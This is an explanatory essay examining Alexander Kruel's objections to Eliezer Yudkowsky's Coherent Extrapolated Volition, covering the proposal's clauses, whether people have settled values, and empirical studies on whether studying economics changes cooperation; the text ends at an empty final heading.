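# Alexander Kruel's Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

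## Yudkowsky's proposal and Kruel's post

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought better and had matured together. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some years after the paper, Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, published a short post called *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Kruel argued that people have no fixed set of wants for an AI to extrapolate, and that trying to extrapolate them would change what people want.

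### A goal without the programmers' mistakes

Yudkowsky divides the task of building a safe superintelligence into three problems. The AI has to keep its goal stable while it rewrites its own code. Someone has to choose a goal worth keeping. And the design must not wipe out humanity by accident, as might happen if programmers trained an AI to make people smile and it filled the solar system with tiny smiling faces. CEV addresses only the choice of goal. Yudkowsky did not consider this the hardest of the three problems, but he complained that it got most of the attention because it was the easiest to argue about.

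Yudkowsky thought that any list of moral rules would leave out most of what people care about. Suppose one could write human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x), with a term for each psychological drive. (He did not believe that people really work this way, and the number is only for illustration.) Ten commandments would at best give the machine ten rough copies, V1 to V10. The machine would go wrong wherever a copy differed from its original, and it would give no weight to U11 and everything after it. It might, for example, restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm.

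Even a complete list would reflect the moral views of whoever wrote it. Slavery once seemed normal, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that people had finished correcting their moral errors. He suggested that people may one day be horrified by practices such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A superintelligence built with the morals of 2004 could make that era's errors permanent. The programmers, he wrote, "are ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He therefore looked for a procedure that would refer the question back to humanity and allow corrections, including to the procedure itself.

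### Fred and the two boxes

People often ask for things that will not get them what they want, so referring a question back to them takes more than asking them. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for that second sense.

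He describes in several ways what goes wrong if a helper who knows where the diamond is simply gives Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and will predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have chosen box B. The example is persuasive because all these descriptions support giving him box B, but in other cases they could support different choices. If learning something made Fred stop wanting diamonds, for instance, it would change what he would choose without showing that he had been mistaken about what he wanted.

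A helper who knows Fred's volition must also decide what to do about it. The helper could advise him, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Yudkowsky then asks Fred what the code of a superintelligent AI should look like, which is a much harder question. Fred here is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might reject many of the beliefs he started with. Chance events along the way would probably lead different future Freds to write different AIs. Yudkowsky insists that some of Fred's present wishes still apply. Fred doesn't know what paperclips are, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

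To work out what Fred would want, the AI needs an extrapolation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". The procedure starts from facts about the real Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and adds what the AI knows about the world. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how it computes a volition from these inputs, writing only that the AI does "something complicated", but he does set conditions on the result.

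### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV, in a sentence he describes as poetic, as what people would wish for if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together".

Fred's diamond illustrates the condition that people "knew more". "Thought faster" covers someone who has the facts but has not worked out what follows from them. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking more intelligently.

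In both examples the aim stays the same, since Fred still wants a diamond and the other person still wants the banana. The aim itself changes in the example for "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If he had less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. This case is favourable to the proposal because one of Fred's present ideals already condemns the murder. Yudkowsky concedes that when someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty may affect millions of later decisions.

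The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the procedure should model how people change one another's minds, rather than extrapolate each person in isolation. Yudkowsky wanted this partly for accuracy and partly to capture the social pressures that make people kinder. The procedure need not model every influence, and he expected that humanity might not want to count the influence of the trashiest television.

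Two further clauses deal with disagreement. CEV applies where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. CEV also applies only where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10%. Under the sentence's final clauses, only the desires that a person would want counted count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would prefer that.

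A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets stricter conditions for the individual. People must know everything the AI knows, think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly, with better self-control or more power to modify themselves. These three conditions do not include growing up together. The restatement recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

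### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

It is much harder to imagine a Fred who knows everything a superintelligence knows than a Fred who knows one more fact. Yudkowsky introduced some rough measures of how far such an extrapolation should be trusted. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, their volition is spread between wanting it and not wanting it. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if given it but complain indignantly if not.

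Distance is the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated volition to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but would then find the conclusion obvious. Fred's repudiation of the murder is an example. At a long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that human helpers should keep to short distances, because they extrapolate badly and like to run other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not extend this rule to a machine with the power of a genie, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted a fatal wish would still have killed him.

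Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, in an area where those volitions have little spread or muddle and there is no strong disagreement. It increases when more people agree, feel more strongly about their wishes, or have a more settled philosophy behind them, and decreases when more people object, though muddled objections count for less.

Yudkowsky added that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". The AI would need little consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow set of futures, and even a warning from very distant future selves could suffice, but it would need a great deal to steer humanity into one. Suppose our unimaginably distant selves have an 80% probability of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky would not have the AI fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would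 have it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grew too large, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the project failed visibly and safely.

This asymmetry is the most reassuring feature of the proposal, but Yudkowsky had doubts about it almost at once, because a rule that requires wide agreement for every large step also protects whatever the programmers happened to write first. In a passage added two days later, he moved the coherence rules to a list of features that humanity might choose for a pleasant world to live in. The starting procedure could include them only if they did not get in the way of replacing it. Yudkowsky had therefore already made the easy veto optional, so a defender of CEV cannot assume it would be included.

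### Kruel as a critic

Kruel's quarrel with SIAI began in 2010 and extended well beyond CEV. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an essay from about 2012, he criticizes the case for donating to the institute. He lists five premises that must all be true for an AI to improve itself explosively, including that such improvement is physically possible, affordable and the default outcome. Four more must be true for SIAI to be a good choice for donors, starting with the premise that it can solve the problem of making an AI friendly. The probability that all nine are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one and is usually much lower, so he judged SIAI a poor bet. He also argues that if unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of destroying humanity and another danger has a 10% chance, work on AI is no better a choice if it is only one-sixth as likely to succeed as work on the other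 danger. Kruel doesn't assign probabilities to his nine premises, so the essay shows where the case for SIAI could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

Kruel's objections to CEV do not depend on his views about how likely powerful AI is. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence exists and that its makers can give it the goal they want, and he asks whether CEV makes sense as that goal.

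Between 2011 and 2013, Kruel also interviewed researchers and writers about AI risk, including Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Littman (*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He asked by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science and programming, how quickly such an AI might make itself vastly superhuman, and how likely it was to cause human extinction within a century. A LessWrong contributor shared some of his doubts about CEV. In *Do you think SingInst is too attached to a specific kind of FAI design?*, the contributor attributed to Kruel the view that the Singularity Institute was too attached to one design for friendly AI (FAI), thought it too early to settle on CEV, and complained that Yudkowsky seemed to ignore most criticisms of it.

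In November 2014 Kruel tried to end the dispute with *Breaking the vicious cycle*, in which he offered to put counterstatements endorsed by MIRI, of any length, at the top of any of his blog posts. He said he had written much of his criticism in a hurry and had very likely misrepresented people, though never on purpose. MIRI's chief executive was not sure the institute wanted to accept the offer, and described the criticisms as a mix of fair points, straw men and irrelevant attacks on character. Kruel apologised for giving offence and deleted or edited many posts, but did not withdraw his arguments about AI risk or CEV. He told Yudkowsky that he objected to being called a liar or a malicious troll, but not to being called wrong.

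It is uncertain whether Kruel would defend the objections today. He now writes a newsletter, *Axis of Ordinary*, about twice a week. The April and May 2026 issues listed on Reletter consist mainly of links to new AI research and contain no stated position on CEV or the danger from AI.

### The post and its five claims

The post on CEV most likely dates from late 2011 or the first weeks of 2012. A LessWrong comment of 4 March 2012 links to it, and the discussion beneath the post cites Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, published in October 2011. The post may be sketchy because it began, by Kruel's account, as a comment that he wanted to put before a larger audience.

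Kruel uses Yudkowsky's poetic sentence as his epigraph and works from it alone, without mentioning spread, muddle, distance or the easy veto. When he repeats the conditions, he has people growing up "closer together", where Yudkowsky wrote "farther together". The slip matters a little, because "farther" describes people who mature in one another's company, whereas "closer" suggests people who become alike.

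He makes five claims:

1. What people want depends on their circumstances, so that a forager raised in another setting might have become a mathematician, and neither set of wants is what the person "really" wants.
2. Knowledge removes some wants, because people stop desiring what they have already learnt.
3. A singleton, meaning a single agent with enough power to decide the course of the whole world, would pull human values towards itself through a feedback loop.
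4. Rationality, which people take up as a means to their goals, also changes their terminal goals, the things they want for their own sake.
5. Extrapolation may become an end in itself, and would then distort what people value.

Someone could accept either of these claims and reject the other. They might be sure that people have settled wants but fear that a ruling machine would change them, or they might expect no such interference but doubt that people have definite wants for the machine to find.

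## Whether people have settled values to extrapolate

Kruel begins with two people who care about very different things. A hunter-gatherer wants success in the hunt and hopes to become chief. A modern computer scientist wants to solve a puzzle about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules: could a large enough random board end with every cell off? In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* Kruel holds that education, culture and surroundings largely decide which of these pursuits a person finds worthwhile. His argument then runs as follows:

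1. The forager wants hunting success and rank.
2. If he had grown up elsewhere, he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality.
3. Both sets of wants are authentic, since each is what the person wants in those circumstances.
4. So there is nothing that the person "really" wants.

Few people would deny that upbringing shapes what people want. The forager example is harder for CEV than Fred's diamond because it involves no mistake. Fred was wrong about which box held the diamond, but the forager has no false belief about hunting that a course in mathematics would correct.

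Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the other steps. Kruel also needs the unstated premise that a person really wants something only if he would want it however he had grown up. Yudkowsky never relies on that premise. His procedure starts from the brain of the actual forager, rather than from what the forager would have wanted after a different childhood.

One commenter on Kruel's post also doubted that the forager and the mathematician want such different things. The commenter argued that mathematicians seldom want a result for its own sake. They enjoy the puzzle or want the status that comes with publishing, and the forager wants status too. That may be true of many mathematicians, but Kruel's mathematician cares "solely" about understanding reality, and some people do seem to love a subject for itself. A defence of CEV therefore should not depend on everyone sharing the same underlying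 motives.

### Varying wants and missing wants

Three claims are easily confused here: that people's wants vary with their circumstances, that one person's extrapolation might end in different places depending on its path, and that different people's extrapolations might not agree. None of these claims implies the others. For example, each person's extrapolation might have a single predictable endpoint that differs from everyone else's, or each person's path might be unpredictable while all the paths lead to the same few endpoints.

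Kruel's example supports only the least controversial claim, that wants vary. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) starts from the premise that culture shapes people's values and proposes a framework for the psychological mechanisms involved. A commenter on Kruel's post wrote that someone from a rich family who suddenly has to live on $1,000 a month will probably find it much harder than someone who has always been that poor and knows where to buy cheap clothes. The value of the money to each person depends on their past, but it may still be quite definite.

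Another commenter turned this point against Kruel: "Dependence on a lot of parameters is not chaos, not absence of a fact". If the forager's wants depend on his circumstances, one should ask what principles he would use to decide what to do in each case. Kruel shows that the forager's wants change with his circumstances, so no single set of wants is right for all of them, but the rule that links his circumstances to his wants may still be well defined.

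This is a good reply to Kruel's conclusion as he words it, but it leaves open which c to use. The forager values hunting and rank in his present circumstances, whereas CEV depends on what he would want with a superintelligence's knowledge and far more time to think. Nobody has ever been in those circumstances, and somebody has to specify them.

A third commenter thought that this was what Kruel had meant. On this reading, if you change a person's context in the directions CEV calls for, so that he is smarter and more the person he wished he were, you will end up modelling "a completely different human", whose values do not fit the original person's. This is a stronger argument than the one about childhoods, because the extrapolation procedure itself causes the changes.

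Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and asked whether today's Fred would recognise the future Freds who could write an AI. His answer, so far as he gives one, is that an extrapolation has to start from the person as he is now and proceed in steps. Asking what definition of wisdom the forager would choose if he were wiser is circular, because the question already presupposes a definition. Instead, one can ask what he would choose if he knew more, then put the question again to the resulting person, keeping track of the growing distance from the original. Each new standard then has the approval of someone slightly closer to the original forager. The original forager might still hate the final result, since a person can endorse each of a hundred small changes but be appalled by their combined effect.

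### One forager with two possible ends

Kruel compares whole childhoods, but much smaller differences might matter. In 2008 a commenter, Marcello, replied to Yudkowsky's posts on metaethics that someone's mood when they hear an argument could affect which arguments they come to trust. If the arguments they trust early on influence what they accept later, two extrapolations of the same brain could reach very different results. Yudkowsky cannot avoid this problem by starting from the actual forager, because both extrapolations start there.

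Bill Hibbard had already made a more general objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He wrote that any prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no single volition that applies across all of them. He found it hard to imagine the extrapolation converging, however powerful the machine. Yudkowsky had accepted the first point a year earlier, when he described the procedure as extrapolating "a spread-out range of possibilities, not the answer". But the futures can differ in many ways and still have something in common that an AI could act on.

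Suppose the procedure can teach the forager mathematics and history in either order. With probability 0.55 (the numbers here are illustrative), he learns mathematics first, comes to love proof, and ends up wanting to live as a mathematician and leave animals alone. With probability 0.45, he learns history first and ends up wanting to lead a people who live by hunting. In either case, he would refuse to be killed.

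| Question | Mathematics first (0.55) | History first (0.45) | Probability of "yes" | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he want to stay alive? | Yes | Yes | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1 | Protect his life, provided other people's volitions agree |
| Does he want to be a mathematician? | Yes | No | 0.55 | Leave it open |
| Does he want to hunt? | No | Yes | 0.45 | Leave it open |

If the AI chose the likelier outcome, it would give him a life he had a 45% chance of rejecting. A blend weighted 55% toward mathematics would be no better, since neither version of him wants that mix.

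If a thousand such foragers had the same odds and learned independently, the expected number of mathematicians would be 1,000 × 0.55 = 550, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16. The total would almost always fall between 500 and 600, even though nobody could predict how any particular forager would turn out. Yudkowsky had something similar in mind when he suggested that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition. But being able to predict a 55 to 45 split does not mean that the foragers agree. They also would not be independent if they had "grown up farther together". A few early converts might tip the group to near-unanimity for mathematics in one run of the extrapolation and for hunting in the next.

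It also matters where the 0.55 comes from. It is a fact about the forager if it reflects the chances in his own life, but if it reflects how often the software teaches mathematics first, the programmers could raise it to 0.9 by having the software do so more often. Yudkowsky's policy is to leave options open after "figuring it both ways", which helps only if the procedure tries a fair range of paths. It is hard to see how anyone could determine that range from the forager's brain.

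### When volitions do not cohere

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that there might be nothing humanity wants, in his sense of the word, and that the procedure must be free to return that answer. If programmers forced a different answer, they would no longer be asking what humanity wants. He later explained that "coherent" specifies which parts of a volition the AI should act on, and is not a prediction that the whole will be coherent. Where an extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", meaning it should keep acceptable outcomes within reach without choosing between them.

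Arbital illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone, however well informed, might object to being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best topping. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips but leave the choice of topping to them. One person's preferences can also conflict. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, so that no ranking fits all three choices. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person takes, work out which one they would enjoy most, or just make sure that nothing is poisonous and let them choose. The helper could also ask what the person would request after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the helper explained this, which would be a small-scale version of Marcello's problem, the helper should go back to one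 of the simpler methods, which extrapolate less.

This answers Kruel's objection if he means that CEV needs a complete and unique set of wants for each person. It also makes CEV much more limited, because an AI that acts only where volitions agree might do little beyond preventing extinction and curing the worst diseases. Yudkowsky seems content with that. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from CEV and would not want it to decide their futures for them.

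One of Kruel's commenters thought CEV aimed at the best possible future and guessed that each individual has exactly one. If that were the aim, the forager's two ends would be a serious problem, because the AI could not tell which to pursue. Another commenter thought there were probably infinitely many utopias that people would choose and stay content with, in which case several answers would do. Someone warned in reply against confusing a world that people would not complain about afterwards with one they would willingly choose. The distinction matters because a superintelligence could presumably make people content with almost anything.

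The pizza example also makes leaving a question open look harmless, because everyone can have their own topping and nobody loses if the AI stays out of it. The forest where the forager hunts is a harder case. One of his extrapolated selves wants to hunt there and the other wants the animals left in peace, and if the AI does nothing, the hunting goes on. When two people have to share one kind of juice, Arbital's advice is to find one they both like or, failing that, to flip a coin or something similar. A coin flip is fair enough for juice, but it would leave to chance something as enormous as the fate of a forest or whether people should go on ageing and dying. Waiting would favour whoever is happy with things as they are.

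Yudkowsky's position on a complete failure to find agreement has also shifted since 2004. Arbital treats it as a sign that the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition and should think again. This is a reasonable first suspicion, since most people strongly object to being killed. But programmers who keep revising the definition until it produces agreement will eventually get some, whether or not people agree. In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to limit this by suggesting that the AI vary only how far it extrapolates and which of two orders of evaluation it uses, and then give up. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

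Giving up also has a drawback. Hibbard pointed out that if a project shut down its own AI because CEV had failed, other groups could still build a superintelligence by other methods.

### Whether reflection brings people together

How much CEV could do therefore depends on how much people would agree after extrapolation. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect more agreement than there is now. He argued that people disagree because they guess differently about facts, reason badly, act on impulses that would be weaker in the people they wish they were, and make decisions they would not want the procedure to count. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

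All the disagreements on Yudkowsky's list come from errors or from things that people would disown, so removing them would not necessarily bring the forager and the mathematician any closer to agreement. Goodwill also leaves many questions open, since two people who love everyone can still disagree about whether it is kind to prolong a painful life. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all share the same fundamental moral questions, and that some may expect their extrapolated volitions to conflict.

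In an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI to humans. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. If a powerful optimiser's goals leave out one thing people care about, such as not being bored, it may fill the future with a single perfect experience on repeat. Carlsmith has friends who endorse that kind of future. If they still endorsed it on reflection, they would be, by Yudkowsky's standard, much like a machine that wants paperclips. There is also no obvious force that would change their values, because unusual values don't lead to failed predictions the way false beliefs eventually do.

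Carlsmith's clearest example is a pair of groups that have a lot in common, including their blogging communities. Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. With P for pleasure and S for suffering, one could write their goals as P − S and −S. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a medicine reduces S from 5 to 3 and leaves P at 10. The classical score rises from 5 to 7 and the negative score from −5 to −3, so both groups approve. But if they had to choose between an empty universe and one in which P is 1,000 and S is 1, classical utilitarians would score the two at 0 and 999, and negative utilitarians at 0 and −1. The classical utilitarians would therefore want the inhabited universe, and the negative utilitarians would prefer that no one exist. This also weakens the paperclip case,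 because a consistent negative utilitarian might not object to a painless extinction.

Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He does not claim to have refuted it, and he thinks plenty of humans would make a far better future than an AI that maximises paperclips would. He worries most about turning a person's values into one consistent formula and optimising it to the limit. An AI that gave emergency help and left disputed questions alone would optimise far less, so his argument is a stronger objection to an ambitious version of CEV than to the modest one Yudkowsky describes.

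Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, doubts that anyone can know whether extrapolation has a unique limit, and would rather start from biology. He defines human values as the preferences humans evolved to have, and would ask AIs to study them as a branch of science. These preferences give only a partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some pairs but not others. For instance, they rank survival far above extinction but do not determine how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion.

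In the comments, Dearnaley adds a refinement that fits the forager well. If people who grow up in danger reliably come to care more about social cohesion, then that conditional rule is itself part of human values. This is the earlier reply about parameters, with a research programme for finding them. A critic objects that human values conflict every day and that politics divides people roughly in half. Dearnaley's definition covers only the values that the great majority share, so he gets agreement much as Yudkowsky does, by leaving out what people dispute.

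Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is far from mature and that many of its hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. Evolved preferences can also be bad for people, as when a taste for sugar and fat leads to diabetes. In such cases he would have the AIs talk with people about what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, and he agreed with a commenter that his proposal keeps a reduced form of CEV. He would perhaps extrapolate only "by a certain distance", without waiting to see whether the process converges. Stopping early leaves less time for people's values to diverge because of a passing mood or the order in which they learned things. Someone would still have to choose the distance, and the forager might want one thing after a year of schooling and another after ten.

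## Whether learning reveals goals or replaces them

Schooling could show the forager a better route to something he already cares about, or it could give him something new to care about. When Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, he changes only an instrumental goal, because he wanted the box to get the diamond. If learning always worked like this, a better-informed Fred would be a good guide to what Fred wants. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Kruel argues that knowledge and the methods of rationality often add and delete terminal goals instead.

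Kruel gives three main examples. You would not watch a film if you already knew it. A hunter who wanted to feed his tribe studies ethics and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in "Obscureistan". Someone who used to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns game theory and starts to defect.

### The film

An AI that asked Fred's all-knowing self which film he would like to see might conclude that Fred has no interest in films. By the same reasoning, he would not want to read the news or solve a puzzle. A commenter on Kruel's post replied that the AI should instead ask the all-knowing self what the present, ignorant Fred ought to do. People recommend films they don't want to see again, and "I don't regret doing that, but I wouldn't do it again" is a coherent attitude.

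The reply works because Fred's better-informed self lost interest only because he got what he wanted, and he still has the same idea of a good film. It also applies to Kruel's remark that supermarkets change the value of hunting, at least for people who hunt for the meat.

Other commenters doubted the example because plenty of people rewatch *Star Wars*. One cited *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (Leavitt and Christenfeld, 2011), which reports three experiments with twelve short stories, including mysteries and stories with an ironic twist. Readers seemed to enjoy the stories more when they knew the ending, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spoiler Alert*. Johnson and Rosenbaum (2015) found that spoilers made stories less enjoyable, and found in a follow-up that the effect varied with personality. *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion*, a 2026 film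 study that tracked viewers' heart rates, suggests that the kind of spoiler and the film's coherence also matter. Kruel's generalisation is too strong, but he needs only some cases in which knowing the ending removes the reason to watch.

Learning something can sometimes leave a person worse off. One commenter recalled a theorem that information can never have negative value, but thought it obviously failed for the ending of a film you had already paid to see. Such theorems apply when information matters only because it improves decisions, whereas a filmgoer also wants the experience of finding out. A good adviser would therefore recommend the film without revealing the ending.

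### The hunter and Obscureistan

Asking a better-informed self for advice helps much less in the hunter's case. That self may tell him to stop hunting and devote his life to distant strangers, and the hunter may reasonably wonder whose goals this advice serves.

He may always have cared about hungry people but known only the ones in his tribe. In that case, hearing about Obscureistan gave an old goal a new object, much as learning about box B did for Fred. Or he may have cared about his tribe because it was his, until a course in utilitarianism persuaded him that strangers count equally. Then he has acquired a new terminal goal. His behaviour afterwards could be identical in both cases. His reaction to the bare facts about Obscureistan, before anyone gave him an ethical argument, would be a clue but not a conclusive one, because an argument can also make someone notice a concern they already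 had.

Kruel asks how much of the change in what the hunter wants comes from using rationality to pursue the old goals, and how much is a side effect of using rationality. This is a good question, but he doesn't say how to measure either part, so the example doesn't show that the hunter's goals were replaced.

### The cooperator who learns game theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 units of money if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player may also care about how much money the other gets. If she gives the other player's payoff a weight of w, she values an outcome at her own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = 0 she cares only about herself, and at w = 1 she cares about both equally.

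| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5 + 0w = 5 | 3w > 2, or w > 2/3 |
| Defects | 0 + 5w = 5w | 1 + w | 4w > 1, or w > 1/4 |

Whatever the other player does, she does best to cooperate if w is above 2/3 and to defect if w is below 1/4. Between these thresholds, her best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. At w = 0.5, for example, she should cooperate if she thinks the other player is less than 2/3 likely to cooperate, and defect if she thinks the chance is greater.

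Suppose she takes a course in game theory and switches from cooperating to defecting. If her weight was 0.1 all along, cooperating was a mistake. Perhaps she had vaguely assumed that her cooperation would cause the other player's, and the course corrected her. If her weight was 0.8 before the course, the table gives her no reason to switch, so either she misunderstood the course or it lowered her weight. Only this last possibility would support Kruel, because studying would have changed what she cares about.

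A commenter replied to Kruel that a player who defects after learning game theory is confused and her goals have not changed. If she wants both players to do well, the commenter argued, game theory gives her no reason to stop cooperating, and she may have defected only because she thought it was the "rational" move. The logic is correct, since game theory does not specify how much anyone should care about other people, but studying it could still change how much people care. Kruel claimed that an agent's goals will change as it learns unless someone designs them to be stable, and whether this happens to human goals is an empirical question.

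Kruel also assumes that the newly educated player gains "a greater payoff". She does if her opponent hasn't taken the course. If both have taken it and both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they used to get.

### Whether studying economics makes people less cooperative

Economics courses offer a rough test, because they teach models in which everyone pursues their own interest. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students in groups of three play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each partner, for real money. They added a random amount to each student's total so that nobody could tell what a partner had done. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Economics majors are more often male, and men defected more, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after they adjusted for sex, year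 of study and the version of the game.

The gap depended heavily on whether students could promise each other to cooperate. When they could, economics students defected in 28.6% of their choices and the others in 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises. Without promises, the rates were 71.8% and 47.3%. If the economics students simply had a much lower w, it is hard to see why an unenforceable promise would bring them so close to everyone else.

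A difference between majors also does not prove that the teaching caused it, because less cooperative people may choose to study economics. Frank and colleagues therefore compared students in earlier and later years, in the games without promises. Among non-economists, the defection rate was 53.7% in the first two years and 40.2% in the last two. Among economists, it was 73.7% and 70.0%. This is consistent with economics training holding back a general drift towards cooperation. However, the older and younger students were different people, and the researchers considered their evidence about training weaker than their evidence that economists and non-economists differ.

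Later studies disagree. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left stamped, addressed envelopes, each containing ten $1 bills, in 64 university classrooms just before upper-level classes. Finders returned 18 of the 32 envelopes left before economics classes and 10 of the 32 left before other classes. The sample was small and the difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that behaviour in a laboratory game may not carry over to ordinary honesty. Students in a separate survey gave an average 68% chance that they would return a lost $100, although finders had returned only 44% of the envelopes, so people's reports of their own values are also unreliable.

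Following the same students over time deals better with the selection problem. Girardi (2024) describes in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* how he and three colleagues tested 207 students at the start and end of a semester, some taking intermediate microeconomics and the rest taking nutrition. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. Frey and Meier (2003) likewise attributed the greater selfishness of business students to self-selection. However, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 business and economics students across three cohorts and found that they became less prosocial over time than comparable students did. Younger students seemed more malleable. One course may be too little to produce an effect that a whole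 degree can.

Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, found signs of both selection and training. They asked business and social work students to divide money with strangers, testing different people at each stage of study. Compared with first-term social work students, first-term business students were about twice as likely to keep everything, and final-term business students about three times as likely. But on questionnaires about broad values, first-term and final-term students in the same field did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that training affects behaviour fairly narrowly and does not change a person's wider values. They also cite a study by Chen and colleagues that used cut-offs in Chinese college admissions to avoid self-selection and found no difference between economics students and others in similar games.

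A change in behaviour may also come from a change in beliefs about other people. With Frank and colleagues' payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), both thresholds for w are 1/2, so a player with a fixed weight would make the same choice whatever the partner did. But when the researchers asked 41 non-economists about a partner whose move they knew in advance, 36 said they would defect against a defector and only about 14 said they would defect against a cooperator. At least 22 would change their move depending on what the partner did. These people seem to care about a partner who cooperates, and much less about one who defects.

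If many people are like this, a course could make them defect more just by convincing them that others will. Gerlach (2017), *The games economists play*, found evidence of this in a game where students at a British university offered a stranger a share of £12. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, compared with £4.75 for arts students and £4.79 for science students. They had a similar idea of what would be fair and, after controlling for sex, were about as likely to mention fairness. But they expected lower offers from others, which statistically accounted for their own lower offers. If so, the economists' goals are much like everyone else's, and the AI would only need to correct their beliefs where they were too cynical. But expectations may not explain everything, since 58% of economics students in the 1993 questionnaire said they would defect against a partner who was certain to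 cooperate, compared with 34% of the others.

The evidence makes it plausible, but does not establish, that years of study can slightly change how much people care about others. Much of the difference exists before the teaching starts. The evidence also puts no upper limit on how much CEV might change people's goals, because an extrapolation would involve far more learning than any university degree.

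### Asking an ideal adviser

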